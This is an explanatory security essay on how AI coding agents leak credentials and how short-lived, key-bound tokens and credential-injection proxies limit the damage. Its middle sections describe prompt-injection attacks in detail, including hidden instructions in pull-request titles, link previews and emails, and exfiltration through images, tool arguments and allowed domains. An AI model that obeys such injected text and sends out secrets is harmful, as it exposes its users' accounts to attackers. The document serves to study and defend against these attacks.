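Blocking a risky file by name does not require recognising its contents. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* describes a rule that rejects any upload adding `settings.local.json` in a `.claude` folder. The rule does not check changes to a copy that the project already tracks, so the developer has to remove existing copies first. It also misses tokens in test files and memory files, so GitLab recommends separately scanning the contents of each upload.

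These checks protect the repository, but by the time they run, the token may already be in a transcript and in a provider's logs. Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove recognisable credentials from a tool's output before it enters the context. This would have caught many of the careless print statements in their sample, but a redactor that relies on patterns can miss ordinary passwords, just as a scanner can.

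A harness can detect the secrets it loaded itself more reliably, because it can search for their exact values. It would then catch `bluebird7` as easily as a GitHub token. Exact matching fails if a program changes the string before printing it, for example by encoding it in Base64, a common way to represent data as text. One skill in the study stored its client secret in Base64. Exact matching also misses values the harness did not load, such as the `temp_clone_token` in a GitHub reply or the unrelated passwords in an environment file that the model opens.

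## How prompt injection turns a readable token into a stolen one

A token in a transcript or an old commit does no harm until someone finds it. Prompt injection removes that wait, because an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions can find the token and send it out. The attacker needs neither access to the developer's machine nor a flaw in the service that issued the token.

### The chain from hostile text to stolen token

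Four conditions have to hold. The agent reads the attacker's text, the model acts on it, a secret is within the agent's reach, and some outward channel carries data to a place where the attacker can collect it. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, and each common defence works on a particular one:

| Condition | Defences that work on it | Why it may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads hostile text | Limiting whose emails, issues or pages it processes; scanning tool results for instructions | Many useful tasks consist of reading strangers' text, and scanners miss some attacks |
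| The model acts on it | Training; warnings in the standing instructions; a second model that reviews each action | Models resist most attacks but not all |
| A secret is within reach | Keeping credentials out of the context window and the sandbox | The agent may be able to read a credential that the developer forgot about |
| An outward channel exists | Allowing only named destinations; blocking outside images; holding back public posts | An allowed site may accept uploads from anyone |

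The programmer Simon Willison has a shorter version called the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. It doesn't list the model's compliance separately, and Willison distrusts protections that depend on it. He considers the outward channel the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts that channel by limiting outbound requests. A hidden instruction can still change ChatGPT's answer in this mode, but there are fewer ways to get data out.

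### Outward channels

The simplest channel is the agent's visible reply, if the attacker can read it, as with a public chatbot or an assistant that answers email. A private reply can also leak text if the application displays images in it, because the application fetches each image from a web address, and that address can contain stolen text. Willison describes a hostile email that used image loading to make the email assistant Superhuman submit the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's Google Form. The attack worked because the application accepted images from Google's document site.

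Another channel is a tool's arguments. An agent that can send email chooses the recipient and the text, so an attacker can inject an instruction to send the token to their own address in the body of an email. The harness receives a valid call to a tool that the developer meant the agent to use.

Web requests are harder to control because an address alone can carry data, even if the agent only reads the page. Anthropic limited Claude's page-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But the tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul used this to build a site whose links let Claude spell out the user's name, home city and employer one letter at a time. Anthropic has since fixed this.

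Limiting an agent to trusted sites helps less if an attacker can have an account on one of them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, restricted outgoing traffic to a list of domains that included Anthropic's API. The security company PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files to that API with the attacker's API key, so the files went to the attacker's account.

An attacker needs no outside server to receive a stolen token if the agent posts it in a public comment. In April 2026, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, the researcher Aonan Guan put an instruction in the title of a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change). Anthropic's security-review agent responded by posting its own API key as a comment. The same injection worked on agents from Google and GitHub. Blocking unfamiliar websites would not have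 helped, because the agent needed access to GitHub to do its job.

### Theft behind a harmless answer

The user may see no sign of a prompt injection. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that automatically preview any web address in a conversation. The preview includes the page's title and description, where the page's owner can hide instructions. The paper calls this implicit prompt injection because the user neither requested that text nor saw it.

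The test agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, with a secret placed directly in its context window. The user always asked it to summarise a page. The hostile instruction was in the page's title, description, body or link text, and it asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. Each of the 16 combinations had 30 runs, for a total of 480.

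In 423 of the 480 attacks (88.1%), the agent sent a request to the attacker's server. It never contacted that server in 120 control runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer was harmless and gave no hint of the request, so someone who checked only the answers would have missed nearly every theft. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from AI companies and the British and American government institutes that test AI, also treats concealment as a critical and neglected part of the problem.

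Splitting the secret is meant to defeat filters that look for a complete key, but it also made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 185 of 240 split runs, compared with 238 of 240 when it sent the secret whole. The first request contained sensitive data in only 26.3% of the split runs, compared with 96.7% of the others. Lan and colleagues present this drop as a gain in stealth. But they count even a fragment as sensitive, so many of those first requests probably contained no part of the secret, and the small model may have mishandled a complicated instruction.

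They then tried several defences, with 30 runs each, on a version of the attack that always succeeded without them:

- A standing instruction never to obey web content reduced the success rate to 66.7%.
- Tags marking web content as untrusted made no difference alone, and reduced the rate to 56.7% when combined with the standing instruction.
- A list of allowed domains reduced it to zero, although the agent still tried to send the secret in every run.
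- A filter for random-looking strings also scored zero, but the agent made no attempts in those runs. The filter had nothing to block, so this is poor evidence that it works.

The experiment favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context, the standing instructions were minimal, and the attacker's domain was plainly not on the allowed list. The 88% figure therefore shows how badly an unprotected agent can fail, but it does not estimate the failure rate of current commercial agents.

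### Agents with orders to keep a secret

*Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) tested agents whose instructions explicitly forbade disclosure. It represents confidential information as a fixed string that one of the agent's tools can retrieve. A run leaks if that string appears in any tool call or model message that the attacker can observe.

This definition avoids arguments about what counts as sensitive, and it suits bearer tokens because a thief needs the exact string. It misses encoded copies, which a thief can decode, so it may undercount leaks.

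Each agent could use email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. In each of 20 scenarios, the researchers hid a secret in one tool and hostile text in the same tool or another. They ran 100 attempts per scenario across 14 attack strategies. All ten agents were vulnerable to at least one strategy. A plain request for the secret worked 1–7% of the time on most models and 39% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B. The attack strategies raised those rates by a factor of 1.3 to 8. Defences such as tagging untrusted text and filtering suspicious inputs cut the success rate by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.7.

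Moving the secret into a tool made leaks more common. Llama 3.1 70B leaked the secret in 22.4% of attacks when it was in the standing instructions and the model had no tools, but in 63.0% when the model had to fetch it with a tool. For the 8B version, the rate rose from 14.6% to 20.3%. In a separate demonstration with real Gmail and Google Drive connections, a hostile email got the two models to find a password in a file and email it to the attacker in 198 of 200 attempts.

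The paper dates from February 2024, but these figures come from a later revision. The ten agents use six open-weight models released in 2024: Llama 3 in three sizes, Phi 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Larger models tended to leak more, partly because the smallest ones struggled to use the tools. Lan and colleagues also expect that better instruction-following could make an agent more vulnerable. But developers have since trained models specifically to resist prompt injection, and the best models of 2026 do far better on the published tests.

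### Coding agents in automated pipelines

GitHub can start an agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request, for example to sort bug reports. On a public repository, anyone with an account can open one. The agent runs on a temporary machine that often holds tokens, it can often post to a public thread, and nobody approves its commands. With a default setup, an attacker may therefore only need to get the model to follow injected instructions to steal a token.

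Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested such setups in the public repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Help Net Security published the findings in July 2026 in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, and Meged presented them at the Black Hat conference in August.

Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that an attack on Claude Code used an injected GitHub issue to steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic paid bounties and issued several patches, but Meged kept finding new ways to extract data. One hid the data in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The last needed no connection to an attacker's server. Anthropic eventually registered the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-54316.

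Google's Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction its operator had set. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that an attacker could read credentials from the environment of the agent's parent process. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity, and changed which inputs Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended.

The OpenAI finding concerned persistence more than theft, because one Codex run could write instructions into `AGENTS.md` that the next run would treat as trusted guidance. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and now documents the file as untrusted input. Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 other public repositories.

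Meged argues that prompt injection only delivered these attacks, and that the flaw was in how the harnesses combined their decisions. A harness approves a command because the command only reads data, and later publishes the output because publishing is the default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged told Help Net Security. Together, they expose a secret on a public page. Meged recommends checking again whenever one stage uses another's output, because a command that is safe when its output stays private may be unsafe when the output is public.

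The patches kept falling short because each closed one route and left the early approval in place. The model still matters, since in most of these attacks, ignoring the issue's instructions would have prevented everything that followed. Novee has an interest in alarming results, but the vendors' fixes confirm that the flaws were real. Microsoft (2026) separately found that Claude Code's GitHub workflow could expose secrets when it read untrusted content.

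An earlier case ended in a real attack. The coding tool Cline used an agent to sort new GitHub issues. Its developers had kept their publishing credentials out of the agent's workflow, but that workflow shared a cache of downloaded software with the one that published releases. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that a prompt injection in an issue title could corrupt the cache and expose the credentials. Before Cline fixed the problem, an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version of the tool. Willison notes that it only installed another agent, OpenClaw. Keeping the credentials away from the agent was not enough, because the agent could change files that a more privileged program later trusted.

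### How well current models resist

Developers can argue that a well-trained model will refuse the injected instruction, so the other conditions hardly matter. The evidence for this has become much stronger. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and try to extract a secret from it, and all 6,000 attempts failed. Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, made 720 attempts against three newer models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions before they run, and none succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on.

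Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives a more mixed picture:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 1,804 attacks | 0.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Coding, earlier adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
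| Computer use, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The fixed attacks came from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, which selected those that worked on many models. The adaptive attacker is a program that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios, and it had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since a real attacker rarely knows the target so well and risks detection with each attempt. That is a good reason not to read 56.87% as a real-world rate, but Novee's work shows that an attacker can rehearse against a public repository that uses a default configuration.

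Most of the coding failures came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable's safeguards detect a risky cybersecurity request. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in the stronger coding test and accounted for every successful attack. Fable 5.1 resisted in all 2,826 requests that it answered itself, though these may have been milder because the safeguards determined which requests it received. A developer who chooses a robust model may therefore get a weaker one for the requests flagged as risky. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, still falls back to Opus 4.8, though its safeguards block about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests.

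Indirect prompt injection attacks on the three versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded an average of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of the time, according to OpenAI's August update, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI used its own attacks, so these rates can't be compared with Anthropic's.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker can send the same hostile email to a thousand inboxes at almost no cost. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent (the result of one tells nothing about the others), the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

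P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On Gray Swan's fixed set, 5 of 7,124 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, so p is about 0.07%. The table also uses the highest of OpenAI's three averages:

| Attempts | p = 0.07% | p = 3.77% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 3.77% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 32% |
| 100 | 7% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 50% | Nearly 100% |

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rate in late 2025 as 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred, where the formula predicts 99%. Failures cluster because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Opus 5 failed in 5 of 2,800 attempts, all five in one of the 14 scenarios. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, the chance of all five falling in the same one would be about 1 in 38,000.

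The formula therefore overstates the danger to most targets and understates it for the weak ones. The average rate in that test was 0.18%, which implies a 16% chance of a break-in after 100 attempts, but the rate in the vulnerable scenario was 2.5%, which implies a 92% chance. A developer usually doesn't know which kind of task their agent is doing. Differences between kinds of work can be even larger. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding test, but that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

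The rate p also changes as attackers learn. Opus 5's failure rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Some of that rise may come from other changes to the test, but a rate measured on known attacks can't account for future ones.

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The attack tricked the agent into running an ordinary-looking program that loaded a hostile file from a downloaded archive. The model never obeyed a hidden instruction, so training it to ignore such instructions would not have helped. In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command.

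One successful attack is enough to compromise a bearer token, because the stolen copy works until the token expires or someone revokes it. Rehberger advises developers to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their network access and keep cloud credentials and private keys out of their environment. An agent that can't read a token can't leak it, however often the model falls for an attack, but it can still misuse whatever access it has.

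## Giving the agent short-lived or key-bound tokens

A developer can give the agent a token that is less useful if stolen. A short-lived token stops working soon after it leaks, and a key-bound token is useless without the matching private key. With either kind, the agent can call services without sending every request through a proxy.

### Minting a temporary token

Nobody wants to create a new API key by hand every few minutes, so a separate program, called a broker, does it automatically. The broker keeps a long-lived credential where the agent can't read it, and uses that credential to obtain a brief one with fewer permissions. Engineers call this minting. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, lists the mechanisms that the large platforms offer:

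| Platform | What the broker does | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Calls `AssumeRole` in the Security Token Service | Temporary access keys, which a session policy can narrow further |
| Google Cloud | Impersonates a service account (an identity for programs) through `generateAccessToken` | A short-lived OAuth access token |
| Azure | Presents an application's own credentials to Entra ID, Microsoft's login service | A short-lived OAuth bearer token |
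| GitHub | Requests an installation token for a GitHub App | A short-lived token for chosen repositories |

In the GitHub example, the developer could register an app, install it on `acme/shop` and give the app's private key to the broker. The broker signs a request with that key, and GitHub returns a token that can only write issues in that repository. If the agent prints its environment, the transcript contains a token that will soon expire, while the private key stays with the broker.

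Hartman has token lifetimes of seconds to minutes in mind, but a broker can't mint a token that is shorter-lived or narrower in scope than the service allows.

For services that use OAuth, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines a general procedure for exchanging one token for another. The broker sends the authorization server a token the broker already holds, called the subject token, which identifies the person the broker is acting for. The broker can request a narrower scope for the new token, and can include an actor token that identifies the agent as a separate party.

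If the request includes an actor token, the new token can name both the user and the agent. An earlier draft by Jones calls this delegation, meaning that the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the user's representative. The alternative is impersonation, in which the new token names only the user, so no one can tell from the service's logs which actions were the agent's.

Exchanging a token does not invalidate the original, according to Descope, which sells login software. If the agent performs the exchange itself, it still holds the broader token and the narrower one adds no protection, so the broker has to perform the exchange. Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* warns that the standard omits details needed for a secure exchange, so the operator of each authorization server has to decide, for example, which clients may exchange which tokens.

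### What a short lifetime buys

Suppose a token lasts for a time L and leaks at a uniformly random moment, meaning that every moment of its life is equally likely. The time it has left, R, is then equally likely to be anything from zero to L, and its average is:

E[R] = L/2

A one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average, and a 60-second token has 30 seconds. If the attacker needs a time t before using the token, the chance that it still works is:

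P(R > t) = 1 − t/L, or zero if t is longer than L

An intrusion that Microsoft disclosed on 5 November 2026 gives a realistic value for t. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes how an attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked credential and signed in to a company's Azure cloud. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for secrets. With t at five minutes, the formulas give:

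| Lifetime | Average time left at the leak | Chance the token works five minutes later | Average use after those five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 0% | None |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 92% | 25 minutes |

Tokens that have already expired count as zero in the last column. A one-hour limit would barely hinder an attacker working at this speed, but a 60-second token would be useless to them.

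The credential in the Microsoft case, however, was a client secret, the long-lived password an application uses to get tokens. The agent used it to sign in as the application, just as a legitimate broker would on Azure. Shorter token lifetimes would have made little difference, because the agent could have requested a new token whenever one expired.

The five minutes also started with the search, and the secret may have been public for much longer. A temporary token in an old commit or transcript would almost certainly have expired before anyone looked for it. A one-hour lifetime is short enough for that kind of leak. The choice between an hour and a minute matters when the attacker is waiting for the token, as in a prompt injection attack. That attacker doesn't need to search, and a script can use the token within a second of receiving it.

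Leaks are not spread evenly over a token's lifetime. If the harness mints a token at the start of a task and the agent's first command prints it, nearly all of the token's lifetime remains.

The five-minute figure is a single observation, and Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that it is not an average of the incidents Microsoft examined. It is also unclear which software the attacker used. Help Net Security's article, which GitGuardian sponsored, names ARTEX, an open-source tool whose AI agents plan and carry out attacks for security testing. But Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed the case only to agentic software in general.

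Other evidence suggests the speed was not a fluke. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* reports that attackers queried an internet provider's subscriber records seven minutes after their first detected activity. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers sometimes used stolen Microsoft 365 session tokens within minutes of capturing them.

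The search can be very quick. GitGuardian gave an ARTEX build a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. The agent started looking for them within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its prompt asked only for a general security assessment. It found eight of the nine in every run where it investigated the repository. The model refused to use them, so the test provides no evidence about the later steps.

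An attacker can do damage with even a minute of access. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that attackers with four stolen application credentials signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes. A stolen 60-second token has 30 seconds left on average, which is enough for about 25 sign-ins at that pace. In one affected organisation, the attackers also created new secrets that were valid until 2028.

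A short lifetime doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token to create other credentials before it expires. A narrow scope can prevent this, because a token that can only write issues in `acme/shop` can't create an administrator, however long it lasts.

Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attack that broad permissions made possible. An attacker who controlled an application's identity made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes, and most of the targeted accounts were lost. Azure had issued that identity five tokens, and the attacker used four of them for deletions. Locks on some resources limited the damage, regardless of how long the tokens lasted.

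### Refresh tokens within the agent's reach

Short-lived access tokens achieve little if the agent can also read the refresh token, as with the `google-workspace` skill that printed both. Until the refresh token expires or the owner revokes it, a thief who copies that output can keep exchanging it for new access tokens. L in the arithmetic above is therefore the lifetime of the longest-lived credential that the agent can read.

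Hartman avoids refresh tokens. Tokens in CB4A can't be renewed, so when one expires, the agent has to identify itself to the broker again. This helps only if the agent's means of identification is hard to steal. A password in an environment variable, for example, is as useful as a refresh token to a thief who can reach the broker.

A hijacked agent can ask the broker for another token and send that one out too. But each request for a token goes through the broker, which can log or refuse it.

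### Binding a token to a key with DPoP

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, is a standard for key-bound tokens that Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, published as RFC 9449. Suppose a company runs an issue tracker at `issues.example.com` that supports it. The agent's client software would work as follows:

1. It generates a key pair. It keeps the private key to itself, and anyone may see the public key.
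2. It asks the authorization server for a token. In a header named `DPoP`, it attaches a proof, a short message that contains the public key and that the client has signed with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the proof and issues an access token with a fingerprint of the public key. In a self-contained token, the fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash in a field called `cnf.jkt`. For a token that refers to a database record, the service can get the same value through introspection.
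4. For every request to the issue tracker, the client signs a new proof and sends it along with the token.

The main part of a proof for creating an issue looks like this once decoded:

```
{
  "jti": "FAKE-ID-001",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://issues.example.com/acme/shop/issues",
  "iat": 1796470000,
  "ath": "FAKE-HASH-OF-TOKEN"
}
```

Each field lets the server rule out a different kind of misuse:

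| Field | Contents | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Sending the same proof twice |
| `htm` | The HTTP method | Using a proof for reading to write something |
| `htu` | The address, without any query | Using the proof at another address |
| `iat` | The time of creation | Using an old proof |
| `ath` | A SHA-256 hash of the access token | Combining the proof with a different token |

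The issue tracker verifies the signature with the public key in the proof. It then checks that the method and address match the actual request, that the proof is recent, and that `ath` matches a hash of the token. These checks show only that the sender holds some private key. To check that the token is bound to that key, the issue tracker hashes the public key from the proof and compares the result with `cnf.jkt` in the token. The token must also pass the usual checks, such as expiry.

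Suppose a thief copies the token from a transcript. If the thief sends it as an ordinary bearer token, a service that supports DPoP has to reject it. The thief could instead generate a new key pair and sign a fresh proof with a valid signature and the correct method, address, time and token hash. But the hash of the thief's public key would not match `cnf.jkt`, so the server would refuse the request with status 401 and the error code `invalid_token`. The thief also can't replace `cnf.jkt` in a self-contained token, because the change would invalidate the issuer's signature.

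A thief who also copies one of the owner's proofs may be able to use the token, but only for the same method and address. Fett and colleagues recommend that servers accept proofs for no more than seconds or minutes. A server can also remember each `jti` and refuse a second use, although this is difficult when several machines handle the same address without sharing memory. The proof does not cover the body of the request, so on a server that doesn't track `jti` values, a thief with a fresh proof for creating an issue could create a different one.

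DPoP works well against accidental leaks. A program computes the signatures, so the private key does not need to enter the context window, even if the token does. A print statement or verbose error message might expose the token and one soon-to-expire proof, but normally not the key.

### Where key binding stops helping

DPoP requires the authorization server to issue a key-bound token and the service that receives it to check the proof. Fett and colleagues expect that a service that doesn't support DPoP would ignore the unfamiliar field and accept a key-bound token as a plain bearer token. This makes it easier to introduce DPoP gradually, but anyone with a stolen token can use it at that service until the service is upgraded.

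For OAuth clients that can't keep a secret of their own, the authorization server can bind only the refresh token to the key and issue ordinary bearer access tokens, so the services need no changes. A thief who copied both tokens could use the access token until it expired but couldn't get another without the key.

The other limit is that any software able to use the private key can sign valid proofs, whatever the reason for the request. If the key is in a file that the agent can read, an injected instruction can make the agent send out both the key and the token. A hardware security module can prevent this by signing messages without releasing the key. But an attacker who controls the agent can still make it sign requests for as long as it is running.

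Such an attacker can also prepare proofs for later, because the client chooses the value of `iat` and can set it to a future date. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on an office computer and takes them to another machine, beyond the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server supplied. Without that measure, `ath` still ties each proof to one access token, so the prepared proofs become useless when the token expires.

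Fett and colleagues conclude that clients using DPoP must still keep out untrusted code. They were thinking mainly of malicious scripts in web pages. A coding agent is a harder case because its purpose is to run code that a model has just written, sometimes after reading a README from an untrusted source.

Mutual TLS binds the token to a certificate instead. In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too and, during connection setup, proves that it holds the matching private key. The service accepts the token only over a connection that uses the certificate the token is bound to. The client doesn't need to sign a proof for each request, and the connection protects the request body as well as the address.

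Mutual TLS is awkward in browsers and requires control over how the connection is made, so Fett and colleagues designed DPoP to work at the level of individual web requests. Mutual TLS protects no better than DPoP against a hijacked agent, which can open a connection with the certificate just as it can sign a DPoP proof.

### Minting first or proxying first

Hartman, who works at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, combines several of these methods in CB4A. The design includes three ways to give an agent access:

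| | Proxy the call | Mint a token | Hand over and revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No real credential | A temporary credential | The real, long-lived credential |
| Services it works with | Any | Those that can issue short-lived tokens | Any |
| Added delay | An extra network hop on every call | One request per token | None |
| Exposure after a leak | Minimal | Until the token expires | Everything the credential allows, until revocation |
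| Hartman's recommendation | Fallback | First choice | Old services with no alternative |

In the last model, the broker gives the agent the actual key and schedules it to be revoked when the task ends. If the revocation fails, the key stays valid indefinitely. Each task also needs a new key. A service that lets the broker create and revoke keys automatically already offers something close to minting. Without that, a person would have to create and revoke them by hand.

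Hartman prefers minting to proxying mainly for practical reasons. A proxy adds delay to every call, has to handle each service's format, and can become a bottleneck. If it fails, every agent behind it loses access. With minting, the broker is involved only when it issues a token, and the large cloud providers have shown that this works at very large scale.

Some of these advantages shrink as token lifetimes get shorter. An agent with 60-second tokens may have to contact the broker 60 times an hour for each service it uses. An agent that makes only one call, such as opening an issue, waits for the broker once under either model. Hartman says minting has no single point of failure, but CB4A requires the broker to stop issuing tokens when its policy service, vault or audit log is unavailable. With 60-second tokens, such an outage would stop every agent within a minute.

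Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues that Hartman has the order backward for most companies today. Posta writes for agentgateway, a gateway that uses the proxy model, and Posta's company, Solo, sells a commercial version. Posta has three main arguments:

- A minted token is still a reusable secret in the memory of an agent that the developer does not trust with secrets. "Shrinking the window isn't the same as closing it," Posta writes.
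- Key binding would solve this if every service checked it, but GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and the great majority of OAuth tokens for commercial web software come with no such check.
- Many services can't mint what the agent needs. A company's login system can't produce a GitHub token for an employee, because GitHub requires that person to approve the access in a browser.

The last argument doesn't contradict Hartman's inclusion of GitHub among the services that support minting, because the two concern different tokens. An installation token lets the agent act as the app, while Posta wants the agent to act as a particular user. An installation token is enough for the issue about the broken login page if the developer doesn't mind it appearing under the app's name. An agent that has to see exactly what one employee can see needs that employee's token. Posta's gateway stores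 that access token with its refresh token and adds the access token to outgoing requests.

Posta admits that this creates a database of everyone's tokens, which is an obvious target for attackers. Minting has a similar weakness because the broker needs access to the long-lived credentials it uses to mint tokens.

The two positions are closer than they look. Hartman wants minted tokens to be key-bound, and where a service doesn't support DPoP, CB4A has a proxy check the agent's proof and then add the real credential. If Posta is right about how few services check proofs, Hartman's rule would send most calls through a proxy. The remaining disagreement is about whether a short-lived, narrowly scoped bearer token without key binding is safe enough to give to an agent. It often will be on a cloud platform with precise permissions and heavy traffic. If a service offers just a static API key, only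 the proxy model keeps that key away from the agent.

Astrix's survey found that static credentials outnumbered OAuth by about six to one, which suggests that the second situation is common. That ratio may make it look more common than it is, because some developers choose a personal access token even when the service could issue a shorter-lived credential.

CB4A is one person's proposal and has no formal standing as a standard. Hartman submitted version 00 to the IETF on 29 March 2026, and on 25 August the IETF's document tracker still listed that version as an individual draft that no part of the IETF had adopted. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months, so it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless someone posted a new version. Developers can build any of the three models without waiting for a standard, as Posta's company already has.

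## How a proxy adds the credential to a request

Fly.io, which hosts other companies' applications, built a credential-injection proxy in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI agents. Its main web application had accumulated access tokens for outside services, and its engineers trusted that application less than the rest of their system. *Tokenized Tokens* (Toews, 2023) describes the proxy, a small program called Tokenizer that holds a private key. The engineers encrypt each access token with the matching public key, so the web application can store the token but can't read it. To call an outside service, the application sends its request through Tokenizer, with the encrypted token in a header named `Proxy-Tokenizer`. Tokenizer decrypts the token, puts it where the service requires it and forwards the request.

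An attacker who took over the web application could get around this by sending a request through Tokenizer to their own server, which would then receive the readable token. Fly.io therefore added host binding, which lets the proxy attach a credential only to requests for named destinations.

An agent is in a similar position to that web application, since it has to call outside services and its owner can't fully trust it. Deno Sandbox, a product for running untrusted code, has a similar proxy, according to *Sprites + Tokenizer*, a thread on Fly.io's forum. GitHub and Cloudflare published their own designs in March and April 2026, and Docker's sandboxes also include such a proxy. The secrets-management company Infisical released one called Agent Proxy, then deprecated it in favour of Agent Vault, which adds the credential in much the same way. Existing Agent Proxy set-ups still work.

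### One request from sandbox to service

Suppose the agent has to open the issue about the broken login page again. This time the real token, `FAKE-TOKEN-12345`, is in a vault that the agent can't read. In the sandbox, `GH_TOKEN` contains the placeholder `FAKE-PLACEHOLDER-001`, a worthless string that stands in for the token, and `HTTPS_PROXY` contains the proxy's address. The model writes the same `curl` command as before, and the request follows the route described in Infisical's *Standalone Agent Proxy*.

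Because of `HTTPS_PROXY`, `curl` connects to the proxy instead of GitHub and asks for a tunnel:

```
CONNECT api.github.com:443 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com:443
Proxy-Authorization: Basic FAKE-AGENT-SESSION
```

The proxy uses the last line to identify the agent and does not send it to GitHub. It returns status 407 if the line is missing, and 403 if the agent's session has expired or been revoked.

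Once the proxy agrees, `curl` starts the TLS handshake that it expects to have with GitHub. The proxy answers in GitHub's place. It presents a certificate for `api.github.com` that its own certificate authority has signed, and `curl` accepts the certificate because the sandbox's settings list that authority as trustworthy. `curl` then encrypts the request and sends it, and the proxy decrypts it:

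```
POST /repos/acme/shop/issues HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Accept: application/vnd.github+json
Authorization: Bearer FAKE-PLACEHOLDER-001
X-GitHub-Api-Version: 2026-03-10

{"title":"Login page returns an error"}
```

The proxy finds a rule for `api.github.com`, replaces the placeholder with the real token and opens a second TLS connection, this time to GitHub, whose certificate it checks in the normal way. GitHub receives the same request with one line changed:

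```
Authorization: Bearer FAKE-TOKEN-12345
```

GitHub checks the token, creates the issue and replies to the proxy:

```
HTTP/1.1 201 Created
Content-Type: application/json; charset=utf-8

{"number":42,"title":"Login page returns an error"}
```

(A real reply has many more fields.) The proxy encrypts the reply for `curl`, and the harness appends `curl`'s output to the context. If the model now runs `printenv`, the transcript will contain the placeholder, which GitHub would refuse, and the agent's session credential for the proxy. Anyone holding that credential can't use it to fetch the GitHub token but can send requests through the proxy, which is one reason Infisical advises operators to let only agent machines reach the proxy's port.

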